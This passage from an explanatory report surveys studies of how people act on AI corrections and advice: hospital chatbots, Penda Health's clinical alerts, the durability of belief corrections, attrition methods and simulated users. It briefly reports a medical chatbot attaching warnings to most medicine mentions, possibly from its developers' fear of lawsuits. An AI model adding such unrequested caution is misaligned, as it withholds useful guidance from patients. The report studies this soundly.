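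After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants changed their portfolio, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation. Counting people would therefore have given a figure of 77%, about twice the pass-through. The figures differ because people who revised their portfolio went only about halfway to the recommendation.

Whether a partial change is good enough depends on the correction. A compromise between two pension portfolios may be sensible. But a student who settles on a sunspot cycle of 55 years has gained very little, and a traveler either takes the earlier train or doesn't. An evaluator should decide before the study what counts as uptake, and report partial changes separately.

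Following the advice changed how much risk participants took but made no detectable difference to their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk. Their original decisions weren't necessarily mistakes, so this experiment, like the donation one, measures responses to advice rather than uptake of a correction. It comes closer to measuring uptake than the donation experiment does, because participants had to change a decision they had already made.

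### Actions that a system records

Logs and official records can show what people do outside a study. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with a public hospital in Sichuan, China. When patients booked an appointment online, the system randomly offered some of them a medical chatbot to use before the visit. For 11,666 visits, the researchers then looked up what the doctors prescribed and which tests they ordered.

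The chatbot was much more cautious about medicines than about tests. It recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the times it mentioned them, but attached warnings to about 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and around 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicines. The doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction. Visits by patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to end with a prescription (the average was 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to include a test (the average was 23%).

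Only 17.1% of the patients with access used the chatbot, so the effect on those who did must have been larger. The researchers couldn't simply compare users with non-users, because users were younger and more often employed. Instead, they divided the effect of the offer by the share who took it up:

4.6 / 0.171 ≈ 27 percentage points.

This assumes that the offer had no effect on patients who ignored it. An evaluator could use the same method for a correction that many users overlook. Dividing the effect on everyone who received the correction by the share who noticed it gives an estimate of the effect on those who noticed. The effect on everyone shows what the assistant achieves as it is, and the effect on those who noticed shows what it might achieve if the correction were more prominent.

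The experiment also lets us compare what patients said with what they did. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients with chatbot access said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of those without it. But the hospital's records show no meaningful difference in whether patients bought the medicines prescribed or completed their tests. A researcher with only the survey would have concluded that the chatbot made patients less compliant. The comparison is imperfect because only 13% of patients answered the survey, and buying a medicine is not the same as taking it.

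Satisfaction was also lower among patients with access, 83.3% of whom were very satisfied, compared with about 86% of the others. Chen and colleagues report significant effects on compliance and on how smoothly patients thought the consultation went, but not on satisfaction, so the difference in satisfaction could be due to chance.

The prescriptions are on record, but it is hard to tell whether the change was good for patients. Doctors in China often overprescribe, so some of the prescriptions that weren't written would probably have been unnecessary, but the records don't show which ones. Chen and colleagues argue that chatbots are cautious about medicines partly because their developers fear lawsuits. If so, the advice may not have been best for patients.

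The records also describe the doctor's actions rather than the patient's. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere. If a patient took the chatbot's advice seriously and raised it in the consultation, but the doctor disagreed, the records would show nothing. An evaluator should check whose decision a log captures before relying on it.

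### How AI Consult's alerts reached clinicians

The best evidence on whether people act on something like a correction comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It displays green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians can ignore a yellow alert but must acknowledge a red one before continuing. Unlike the chatbots in the advice studies, the tool responds without being asked to something the clinician has just written or left out.

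Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an alert that worked. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, was treating a four-month-old boy for what looked like a cold. She received a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a sound that suggested a heart defect and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and started treatment. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent the child home.

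*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics. The researchers worked for Penda and OpenAI, which funded the study. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the tool. The study's main measure of uptake was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last check of any part of the notes still came out red. If a clinician fixed the problem, the tool checked the notes again and the result usually turned yellow or green.

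The tool also ran for the clinicians without access, but showed them nothing. Penda used these hidden alerts to measure how often those clinicians fixed the problem by themselves. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool left 20% of visits in red, compared with 40% for those without it, a treatment effect of 20 percentage points.

The tool had hardly any effect in the early weeks, when both groups left 35–40% of visits in red. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, but some arrived too late because the software was slow, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicines. The rate fell only after Penda sped up the software, adjusted when alerts appeared, coached the clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. Someone who graded only the text of the alerts would probably have missed most of these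 problems.

A log of alerts may not show whether anyone saw them. During the first month, an infant whose clinician had access to the tool died after the tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw these alerts, because the software did not yet record acknowledgements and did not display red alerts reliably.

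The left-in-red rate also misses some of the benefit. The share of visits whose first check came out red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid the mistakes that set off alerts, an improvement that counting only resolved alerts would miss.

### From fewer alerts to fewer errors

A visit can end in green without good care, because the model that raises the alert is also used to judge whether the clinician has dealt with it. A clinician can sometimes clear the alert by writing a longer note. By the end of the study, notes had a median length of 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it.

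Korom and colleagues therefore asked 108 physicians to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about 5.5 and 7 fewer per 100 visits. The colours were also somewhat related to quality, as physicians found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red, compared with 20.5% where it was left in green.

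This is much better evidence than the colours alone, but the physicians were still judging care from the notes. They agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. Ratings by language models showed a larger reduction in treatment errors, of 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because a language model had also checked the notes as the clinicians wrote them.

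In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This small difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients benefited. In their trial, 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics worked with or without the tool, and 9,691 patients took part. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that the researchers randomly assigned clinicians rather than individual patients. Randomising individual patients would have blurred the difference between the groups, because clinicians could use what they learned from an alert when treating later patients without the tool.

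A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought that 71.6% of these decisions were not clinically justified. Rejecting a bad alert is a success, as in the research on reliance, but there were too few bad alerts to explain most of the gap between the share rated appropriate and the share fully followed. There was also no control group for these figures.

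The panel rated the care recorded by clinicians with the tool more highly. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But clinicians with the tool were not detectably better at prescribing antibiotics for fever, avoiding unnecessary malaria drugs, or diagnosing high blood pressure and malnutrition, which the panel's general ratings should partly reflect. Some of these comparisons used small samples. Still, clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement in ratings may have come from better notes rather than better care.

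### Why the trial found no clear benefit to patients

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this result was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.55 to 1.08).

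The AI group had more failures but lower adjusted odds, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw percentages partly reflect where people were treated. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it depends on the statistical model. Michigan Public reported it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead readers into thinking that fewer people in the AI group had a treatment failure.

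The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. It had 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result, only if the tool halved treatment failures from 2% to 1%. That was a lot to expect. In the 2025 study, the tool reduced the share of visits left in red by 20 percentage points. If it did the same here, and the patients in those visits had the average 2% risk of treatment failure, then even preventing all their failures would have lowered the overall rate only to 1.6%. Patients whose visits set off red alerts are probably at higher risk than average, so the lowest achievable rate may be below 1.6%, but a halving would still have been a surprisingly large effect.

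Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients, by the usual formula and with the trial's own allowance for clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The confidence interval just excludes a halving of the odds, so the tool probably doesn't have the large effect that the trial was designed to find. The interval includes reductions of up to 45% as well as a small increase, so the trial shows neither that the tool doesn't help patients nor that it prevents a quarter of treatment failures.

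Factors other than low power could also explain the result. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, whereas in the earlier study the effect on alerts appeared only after Penda began coaching and ranking clinicians. The trial also started four days after that study ended, in almost the same clinics. The groups may have been more alike because some clinicians in the control group remembered what they had learned from using the tool before, or picked up habits from colleagues who still had it.

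Two weeks may also be too short. If Njeri had sent the baby home with an undetected heart defect, his cold might have cleared up, and he might not have counted as a treatment failure. Some patient outcomes, such as not seeking care elsewhere, can even make bad prescribing look like good care. In the 2025 study, patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the inappropriate medicines.

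Evaluators can get more statistical power from the same number of patients by comparing only visits in which the tool found a serious problem, using hidden alerts to identify them in the control group. When Korom and colleagues compared visits with at least one red alert about the diagnosis, diagnostic errors were 31.5% lower with the tool, compared with 16.0% across all visits. But clinicians with the tool had also learned to avoid red alerts, so their visits that still produced one may have been harder than those in the control group. Evaluators can use this comparison to see where a benefit comes from, but should keep the comparison of all patients as the main result.

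### Applying the method to code review

Software companies could measure uptake in a similar way. An AI reviewer comments on a programmer's proposed change before it becomes part of the product, and the version history records every later edit. This makes code review better for studying uptake than ordinary chat, where the user's next message may be the only record.

The obvious measure is the share of comments after which the programmer edits the lines in question. This share can be too high, because programmers often rewrite those lines for other reasons or make a trivial edit to get rid of the comment. It can also be too low, because the right fix may be in another file. And a higher share isn't always better, because programmers should ignore comments that are wrong.

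Penda's hidden alerts suggest a better design. The AI would review every proposed change, but the company would show the AI's comments to only a random half of the programmers. Experienced reviewers who didn't know which programmers had seen comments would then judge whether each comment was right and whether the final code still had the problem. If programmers fixed 70% of the real problems when they saw the comments and 45% when they didn't, the treatment effect would be 25 percentage points. The company could also count the faults customers later reported, but serious faults are rare and may take months to appear, so it would face the same difficulty as the trial in Kenya.

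## Checking whether the change lasts

Most of the belief ratings described so far were taken minutes after the exchange. But the sunspot student needs the right figure on the day of the exam, which may be weeks away. To find out whether a correction lasts that long, researchers have to contact the same people again and repeat the measurement.

### Running a delayed follow-up

The interval should depend on when people will need the corrected belief, which for the student is the day of the exam. Where there is no natural date, two follow-ups are much more informative than one, because they can distinguish an effect that halves in the first week and then holds steady from one that fades gradually. A follow-up after only a day or two is less useful, since many people will remember the number they gave and repeat it.

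Studies lose more participants over longer intervals, though much depends on how the researchers recruit and pay them. In the advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 95% of participants came back after two to three weeks. Other studies have lost a third of their participants in two months.

The follow-up should repeat the original question word for word, since a change in wording could change the ratings. But people can learn the approved answer to one question without changing their minds about much else, so the survey also needs a reworded item. For example, it could ask the student who rated "Sunspots increase every hundred years" when to expect the next peak after one in 2014. It also helps to mix both items with unrelated statements, and to leave the correction out of the invitation so as not to remind people of it.

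An early follow-up survey can also remind participants of the correction, making its effect look more durable in later surveys. Researchers can test for this by sending the early survey to a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves at the later follow-up.

The control group has to answer the same surveys at the same times until the end of the study, because people go to lectures, read the news and forget things whether or not an AI has corrected them. This means researchers have to wait until after the last survey to tell the control group the truth.

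### Calculating retention

Retention is the share of the treatment effect that remains:

retention = treatment effect at the later date / treatment effect just after the exchange

In the earlier sunspot example, the correction had a treatment effect of 15 points. Suppose the researchers survey both groups again after a month.

| | Before | Just after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief, corrected group | 70 | 45 | 45 |
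| Average belief, control group | 70 | 60 | 54 |
| Treatment effect | – | 15 | 9 |

The later effect is (70 − 45) − (70 − 54) = 9 points, so retention is 9/15, or 60%. The corrected group has not gone back to its old belief at all, so anyone who looked only at that group would conclude that the correction had lasted perfectly. But the control group has partly caught up, perhaps because a lecturer mentioned the right figure. Retention below 100% therefore means that the correction's advantage has shrunk, not necessarily that people have relapsed. Researchers should publish both groups' averages so that readers can tell whether the corrected group relapsed or the control group caught up.

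Retention is also a ratio of two uncertain estimates, so it can take almost any value when the immediate effect is close to zero. A correction can have high retention and still achieve little. One that lowers belief by 4 points and retains the full reduction achieves less than one that lowers belief by 20 points and retains half the reduction.

### The two-month result for conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that an AI's corrections can last comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They used essentially the procedure they later adapted for *Just the Facts*. GPT-4 Turbo argued with 60% of the participants against the conspiracy theory each had named, and chatted with the rest, the control group, about something unrelated.

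The treatment effect was 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7) in Study 1 and 12.3 points in Study 2, which changed the wording of the opening question and dropped a questionnaire about other conspiracy theories. Belief in the treatment groups fell by 21% and 19% of its starting level, hence the often-quoted figure of 20%. A 20% fall takes someone from 80 to 64, so most participants still leaned towards believing the theory. In Study 1, 27.4% of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

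Only Study 1 had follow-ups. The researchers surveyed 631 participants after ten days and 529 after two months, and found no detectable change in belief since the end of the conversation. The estimated changes were under one point both times.

An effect can shrink even while ratings hold steady, as in the sunspot example, but the comparisons with the control group suggest that most of this one survived. Participants had also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories. For those they had believed at the start and the conversation had not covered, ratings fell immediately by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group, a difference of 6.1. Two months later the difference was 5.3 points, so about 88% of the effect remained.

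Costello and colleagues recalculated the effect on the theory people had discussed, assuming that everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief. This left an effect of 12.7 points, about three-quarters of the original. They put the missing share at 14%, which is close to the 16% who missed the ten-day survey but far below the 32% who missed the two-month one. If the effect was still 16.8 points among those who returned after two months and zero among the missing third, the average would be roughly 11 points, which is still large for an eight-minute conversation.

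### Corrections to the 2024 data

In June 2026, the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while the journal investigates. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the screening rules in the paper did not match those in the published analysis code. An error in merging code had also added extra rows to the public dataset. These problems made some of the paper's exact numbers hard to reproduce. Costello, Pennycook and Rand gave *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating that analysis when it issued the notice.

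In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After proper screening, Study 1 has 748 participants and Study 2 has 1,346. The authors' version of the 2024 paper gave 774 and 1,553, which did not add up to the 2,190 in its abstract. The revised abstract counts 2,044 believers who rated their theory both before and after the conversation. It still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect remained two months later. The archive refers readers to a fuller package on the repository Zenodo, which includes the code, a detailed list of the corrections and replacement supplementary materials.

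Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in the same article that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

The immediate effect looks secure, because the revised abstract reports only about 7% fewer participants than the original and other researchers have found the effect with new participants. There is less evidence for the two-month result. It comes from one of the two studies, with a third of the participants missing, and Nyhan doesn't mention a delayed follow-up in his brief statement.

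### When the control group moves too

An independent team used the same survey template to test corrections of more ordinary errors, and found that the effect shrank over time but lasted. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, asked 375 people to rate 16 false statements about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brain. Some participants then had a three-round conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the statement they believed most strongly. Others read a textbook-style passage about theirs, and a control group chatted with the same AI about something unrelated. The table shows average belief among people who completed every survey.

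| | Before | Just after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Unrelated chat (control) | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

Ten days after talking to the AI about their misconception, people believed it slightly less than they had just after the conversation. But belief in the control group had fallen by almost eight points in the meantime, so the treatment effect shrank from 35.1 points to 29.4 (84% retention). By two months it was 20.3 points (58% retention). Of the 14.8 points lost by then, about ten came from falling belief in the control group and only five from treated people drifting back towards the misconception.

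Regression to the mean probably explains most of the fall in the control group. Corbett and Tangen picked out each person's highest rating out of 16, and many of those ratings will have been unusually high for that person. In their pilot, the ratings of each statement had an average correlation of 0.733 over ten days. Participants in the control group initially gave all 16 statements an average of about 47, so the formula for regression to the mean predicts a rating at ten days of

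47 + 0.733 × (89 − 47) ≈ 78,

and the actual average was 77.7. The fall did not show up just after the chat, presumably because people remembered the number they had given a few minutes earlier. People who had just heard a case against their belief had more reason to reconsider that number. If so, the immediate comparison exaggerated the effect of the conversation, and less of it has faded than a retention of 58% suggests.

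In Corbett and Tangen's study, the AI conversation led the textbook passage by 9.8 points just after the session, 12.2 at ten days and 8.1 at two months, adjusted for starting beliefs. The two-month lead was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 17.3), so Corbett and Tangen report that the conversation beat the passage only at the first two points, and conclude that such brief interventions need reinforcement. But the two-month lead was only slightly smaller than the first, so the advantage may have lasted almost in full, in a study too small to confirm it. The passage also addressed the misconception only indirectly, while the AI challenged it openly, so the lead may have come partly from the open challenge rather than entirely from the conversation.

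A study can't detect changes like these if it stops surveying its control group. Rani, Mahajan and colleagues studied 434 women with low literacy in a district of Delhi for *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026). Most of the women watched a 12-minute AI-generated video in Hindi that corrected ten false beliefs, such as that vaccines cause infertility. The video had two versions with the same script, one with a presenter who looked like a health worker from the women's own community and one with a presenter who looked Western. A control group answered the questions without seeing a video.

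The researchers scored beliefs from −1 (full agreement with the misinformation) to +1 (full rejection). Scores rose from 0.203 to 0.324 among women who saw the community presenter, and from 0.135 to 0.199 among those who saw the Western one. Both gains were still present two and three weeks later. The final analysis included 350 of the 360 women who watched a video, a high share for a field study.

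Rani and colleagues did not survey the control group again, reasoning that it had received nothing whose effect needed tracking. But the women in the video groups answered the same questions several times and may have discussed them at the literacy centres where the researchers recruited. They might have improved somewhat even without a video, so we can't calculate from this study how much of the videos' effect lasted. The comparison between the two presenters is sounder, because both groups stayed in the study to the end. The community presenter's advantage had not shrunk after three weeks.

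More than half of the difference behind the headline result, a 30% reduction in misinformation belief, existed before the video started. After the video, the women who saw the community presenter scored 0.324, while the control group scored 0.039. The difference of 0.285 is 30% of the distance from the control group's score to full rejection. But the women who saw the presenter had already scored 0.203 before watching.

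The study's most useful feature for other researchers is its paired questions. Each false belief had two differently worded questions, and every survey after the video included some that the woman had not seen before. In the first session, women who saw the community presenter scored 0.123 higher than the control group on new questions, less than half the difference on repeated ones. Answering a question before the video may have made women more likely to notice the answer in it. The correction may not have carried over to new wordings at all, because the presenter group already had a larger lead before the video, 0.164 on the repeated questions.

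### Accounting for people who do not return

The first check is whether the groups lost people at the same rate. By two months, Corbett and Tangen had lost 20% of their control group, 11% of the AI conversation group and 8% of the textbook group. Even if the rates are equal, different kinds of people may leave each group. Researchers often compare the starting beliefs of those who returned and those who didn't. Comparing their ratings just after the exchange is also useful, because people whose minds the AI changed may be more willing to come back.

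If we assume that people who didn't return went back to their original belief, we are being cautious about the corrected group. But the same assumption keeps average belief high in the control group, which makes the correction look more effective. A stricter version assumes that the missing people in the corrected group went back completely to their original belief, while those in the control group changed as much as the rest of their group. Using this version with Corbett and Tangen's averages lowers the two-month effect from 20.3 points to about 16.5, and the share of the initial effect that remained from 58% to 47%.

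In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American conservative activist. People who suspected a conspiracy talked to a version of Google's Gemini that argued against it, read a list of 15 facts about the event, or chatted with Gemini about cats and dogs. The debunking conversation lowered belief in people's own theories by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with the chat about pets.

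Later surveys asked about different events or beliefs, so they tested whether scepticism had carried over to something new, not whether the original correction had lasted. A month after the Kirk experiment, the debunking group scored 3.3 points lower than the others on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that small secret groups control world politics. The difference was barely statistically significant.

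The first method was inverse-probability weighting, which counts returning participants for more if people like them seldom returned. If half of the people with a certain profile came back, each of them counts twice. Weighting reduced the difference from 3.3 points to 2.3, which was no longer significant. The unweighted figure was probably too high, because those who returned were not typical of their groups. Just after the experiment, returners in the debunking group had been somewhat less inclined than non-returners to suspect a cover-up, while returners in the other groups had been somewhat more inclined to suspect one.

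The second method, Lee bounds, calculates the best and worst cases. In the Kirk experiment, 85.7% of the debunking group returned, compared with 81.6% of the others. To equalise the rates, a researcher removes the surplus from the debunking group, about 22 of 454 people. Removing those with the strongest conspiracy beliefs gives the most favourable estimate, and removing those with the weakest gives the least favourable. The true effect should lie between the two, provided that the conversation didn't make some people more likely to return and others less. The estimated reduction ranged from 1.1 to 5.7 points, but the range also included zero once ordinary statistical uncertainty was added.

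The evidence that scepticism carries over to new events is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman on Trump's property. Participants who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds, compared with other participants, of believing that the truth about this second event would stay hidden from most people. An earlier version of the abstract called them "half as likely" to believe conspiracies about it, which overstates the result. If 60% of the other participants believed this, half the odds would mean that 43% of those who had talked to the AI did, not 30%.

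In the Kirk follow-up, the conversation made no detectable difference to beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. This study is the more reliable one, because the researchers preregistered the analysis and 84% of the believers returned, compared with 58% in the Trump follow-up. But the Trump follow-up asked about a second attempt on his life, which is much closer to the original topic than the church shooting was. Costello, Rabb and colleagues now call the evidence for carry-over suggestive.

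### How quickly fact-checks fade

An ordinary fact-check is much shorter than a conversation tailored to one person's reasons, and its effect seems to fade sooner. Alexander Coppock and colleagues tested fact-checks on 17,629 people during the 2020 US election, in the research whose two-week claim they later withdrew. They measured retention by dividing each fact-check's later effect by its immediate effect and pooling the results. Their article reported that 66% of the effect remained after one week and 50% after more than two. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* corrects these figures to 48.9% and 34.3%.

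The wrong percentages were left over from an earlier draft. The only statistical support for an effect after two weeks came from a line of code that analysed the one-week survey by mistake. The confidence interval for the corrected two-week figure runs from −7% to 76%, so the effect may have disappeared or mostly lasted.

The average of 34.3% doesn't describe a typical fact-check either. The researchers followed six claims for more than two weeks. One correction, about whether Trump had responded "Good" to the separation of children from their families, kept almost all of its effect. The other five no longer had a detectable effect, and two of the estimates pointed in the wrong direction. An evaluator who tests only one false premise could therefore get almost any answer about durability, and should test several.

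The fact-checks kept 49% of their effect after a week, and Corbett and Tangen's AI conversation kept 84% after ten days. These figures aren't directly comparable because the studies differed in their topics and participants, and Americans in an election campaign were probably hearing political claims every day. Within Corbett and Tangen's study, the textbook passage kept 65% of its effect at ten days and 47% at two months, somewhat less than the conversation. These percentages are imprecise. The confidence interval for the conversation's two-month effect, 10.3 to 29.6 points, is compatible with retention of anywhere from about 30% to 85%.

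Most pushback from an AI assistant is a sentence or two in a longer reply, which is closer to a fact-check than to a debate. Until someone directly tests how long its effect lasts, evaluators would be wise to plan for the effect to halve within about a week.

### Why corrected beliefs drift back

People who have been corrected may return to a false belief because they forget the correction or encounter the falsehood again. An assistant that keeps a record of past conversations could remind forgetful users when the subject next comes up. Users who will keep hearing the falsehood from friends would benefit more from an explanation of why it sounds convincing and where it goes wrong.

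In their consensus statement, van der Linden and colleagues identify forgetting as the main cause. The fact-check results fit this explanation, since much of the effect disappeared in the first week and the later loss seems to have been slower, as is usual with forgetting. But renewed exposure during the election campaign could have produced the same pattern.

Researchers who use AI conversations disagree about how memorable the conversations are. Costello, Pennycook and Rand think participants considered the arguments seriously, which tends to make a change in belief last. Corbett and Tangen suggest that a conversation may persuade people partly because it is so easy to follow, and that this kind of persuasion fades once the explanation is no longer fresh. Neither study tested what participants remembered of the conversation, so the disagreement is unresolved.

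The evidence on whether renewed exposure to a falsehood undoes a correction is also indirect. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a later correction reversed the rise in belief that a conspiracy-promoting AI had caused. If people are persuaded by the latest good argument they hear, a new argument for the falsehood may well undo a correction too. But those participants heard the falsehood before the correction, whereas in a relapse the correction comes first.

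Simply repeating a falsehood may be enough to raise belief in it. This illusory truth effect probably explains why belief rose in the control group of Swire-Thompson and colleagues. A follow-up that asks people to rate a falsehood again also exposes them to it a little more, which is another reason to give the control group the same surveys.

The women in Delhi presumably kept hearing some of the false beliefs from family and neighbours. The community presenter's advantage was largest for beliefs that the community reinforced, such as blaming women for infertility, and the gains still lasted three weeks. This suggests that hearing a false belief again doesn't always undo a correction quickly, but the evidence is weak because the study had no control group.

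An experiment could separate the two causes by correcting participants and then randomly dividing them into four groups. A week later, one group would see the false claim again, one would get a reminder of the correction, one would get both and one would get neither. If belief drifted back as far with neither as with the false claim alone, forgetting would be the more likely cause. A fifth group, which never received the correction, would show how much belief changes without it. The false claim should be invented, because participants could come across a real one in daily life. The last survey should also ask what participants remember of the correction, but only after they have rated the claim, because the question could remind them of it.

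## Using simulated users in place of people

Following hundreds of people for two months is slow and expensive, and by the end the company may have replaced the assistant that corrected them. Some researchers therefore have language models play the users. A study with thousands of simulated users can finish in an afternoon. But its results are only predictions about people, so researchers need evidence that such predictions are accurate.

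### How a model can stand in for a person

| What the model does | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rates a belief before and after a reply | A persona, a starting belief and the reply | Whether a person skimming the reply would notice the correction |
| Writes the user's next message | The conversation so far, and the option of not replying | What users believe but don't write |
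| Holds a whole conversation | All of these, plus a goal and some way for its beliefs and knowledge to change | How people behave once an early error has sent the conversation off course |

Belief ratings are the simplest measure to simulate. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, used two prompts. In the first, the model received a persona and a statement, and gave a rating from 0 to 4 with a short reason. In the second, it received its own rating and reason along with other people's ratings of the statement, and rated the statement again. To test a correction, an evaluator would replace the other people's ratings with the assistant's reply.

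If the model writes only the next message, researchers can start from a real conversation and compare the simulated message with what the user actually wrote. When it simulates a whole conversation, as with the patients in the study by Bean and colleagues, it can go wrong in more ways. In τ-bench, a widely used test of AI agents, the simulated user ends the conversation only when its goal has been met. As *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out, such a user can't decide against the goal, so a simulated sunspot student built this way could never copy three search phrases and close the window.

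The persona usually consists of age, sex, education and perhaps some personality scores. The starting belief matters more, as the comparisons with real people below show. Limited knowledge is the hardest trait to simulate, because a model playing the sunspot student almost certainly learned in training that the cycle lasts about eleven years.

Telling a model to act ignorant does not work well. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on reading tests. The pupils answered about 69% of the questions correctly. Six models, told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who "may not always answer correctly", scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Random guessing came closer to the spread of the pupils' scores than any of the models did.

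Balog and Bakken got answers closer to the pupils' by limiting what the model could use. The model first read the text and noted down a few facts, then answered in a separate step from those notes alone. An evaluator could try something similar with corrections. One step would pick out what a hurried student would remember from a 47-line reply, and another would rate the belief from that. The simulated student could then at least miss the sentence about sunspots, though the model would still have its earlier information about them.

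A simulated user's knowledge also has to change during a conversation. *KnowSim* (2026) builds simulated users that learn as they talk and compares them with simpler ones, including one that starts with a detailed profile of what the user knows but has no way to update it.

### Reproducing the difference between conditions

A simulator can match people's average behaviour and still be useless for testing corrections. In the earlier sunspot example, belief fell by 25 points in the corrected group and 10 in the control group, a treatment effect of 15 points. If a simulator produced falls of 18 points in the corrected group and 17 in the control group, its average fall across both groups would be 17.5 points, the same as for people, but its treatment effect would be only 1 point. An evaluator who relied on it would conclude that the correction does almost nothing.

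The central test is therefore whether the simulator reproduces the *difference* between conditions. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, applied this test to next messages. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. In each, the user had stated a position and the assistant had either clearly challenged it or explicitly endorsed it. Simulators read the conversation up to that point and wrote the next message. A language model then judged whether each message, real or simulated, objected to what the assistant had written. Huang's measure is the stance gap:

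D = (simulated objections after challenges − simulated objections after endorsements) − (real objections after challenges − real objections after endorsements)

A simulator that objects 10 points too often in both conditions still gets a D of 0, because the excess cancels out. A negative D means the simulator reacts less than people do to whether the assistant agrees with them.

Among users who replied, 20.5% objected after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, objected 27.1% of the time in both cases, so

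D = (0.271 − 0.271) − (0.205 − 0.082) ≈ −0.12,

with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to −0.08. Other simulators came closer.

| | Objected after a challenge | Objected after an endorsement | Stance gap D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +0.05 |
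| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +0.08 |

Each D uses the real replies from the same conversations, so the real rates behind it differ slightly from row to row. The Claude figures come from only about 200 conversations, so they are much less precise. Still, Sonnet and Opus were clearly more sensitive to the assistant's stance than Luna on the same conversations, even though they objected far too often. Matching how often people object is therefore a separate task from matching how much their objections change with the assistant's stance.

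### A simulated user that checks facts

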